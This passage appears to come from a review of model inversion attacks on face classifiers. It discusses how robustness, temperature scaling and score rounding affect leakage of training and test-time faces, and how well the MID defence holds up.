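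Smith and colleagues also found that more robust classifiers, which are harder to fool with tiny malicious changes to a picture, leaked more about their training faces. Their formula, fitted to undefended classifiers and three defences, predicted leakage reasonably well for the other training methods (a pseudo-R² of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect fit). The one method that the adapted attacks didn't affect deliberately sacrifices robustness, and the attacks' success rate against it stayed at 5.8%.

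The way researchers score these attacks had hidden part of the relation. For one robust classifier, the usual scoring network recognised the target in 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a robust one recognised it in 90.1% of the same pictures.

Neither study gave the attacker the output for a victim's private photograph, so we can only infer what they imply for test-time inversion. The temperature experiment is the clearest reason to be cautious about that inference. Suppose a classifier has logits of (2, 1, 0) and returns (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.25 gives (8, 4, 0) and scores of (0.982, 0.018, 0.0003). A search for a typical class member may now stall. A test-time attacker who knows the temperature can take logarithms of the scores, multiply their differences from the third by 0.25 and recover the original differences of 2 and 1. An inversion network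 could learn the same correction from examples. Changing the temperature can therefore greatly reduce the threat to training data without reducing the threat to test-time inputs.

Rounding the sharper scores to two decimals would change this, because they become (0.98, 0.02, 0.00) and the third logit can no longer be recovered. False confidence might therefore protect the input when a service also rounds its scores. It could also stall a test-time attacker who searches for a matching picture instead of training an inversion network.

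The finding about robustness could mean that test-time inversion is either harder or easier against robust classifiers. A robust classifier's scores change less when the input changes slightly, so a device needs less noise to hide small differences. But robust classifiers also tend to rely on features that people can see, such as the shape of a face, and scores based on those features might produce more recognisable reconstructions. A provider that made its classifier more robust to protect its users could also expose the people in its training set.

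MID, a defence tested against both kinds of attack, trains a classifier so that its outputs contain as little information about the input as its task allows, which is a sensible aim for either threat. Smith and colleagues found that adapting an attack that searches for training faces raised its success rate on a MID classifier from 39.1% to 59.0%. Zhou and colleagues tested MID against an inversion network that works from confidence vectors, and found that it raised the reconstruction error on FaceScrub by about 10% and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.9 points. The photographs reconstructed in that test came from the classifier's own training set, so the result may not hold for a new user's photograph.
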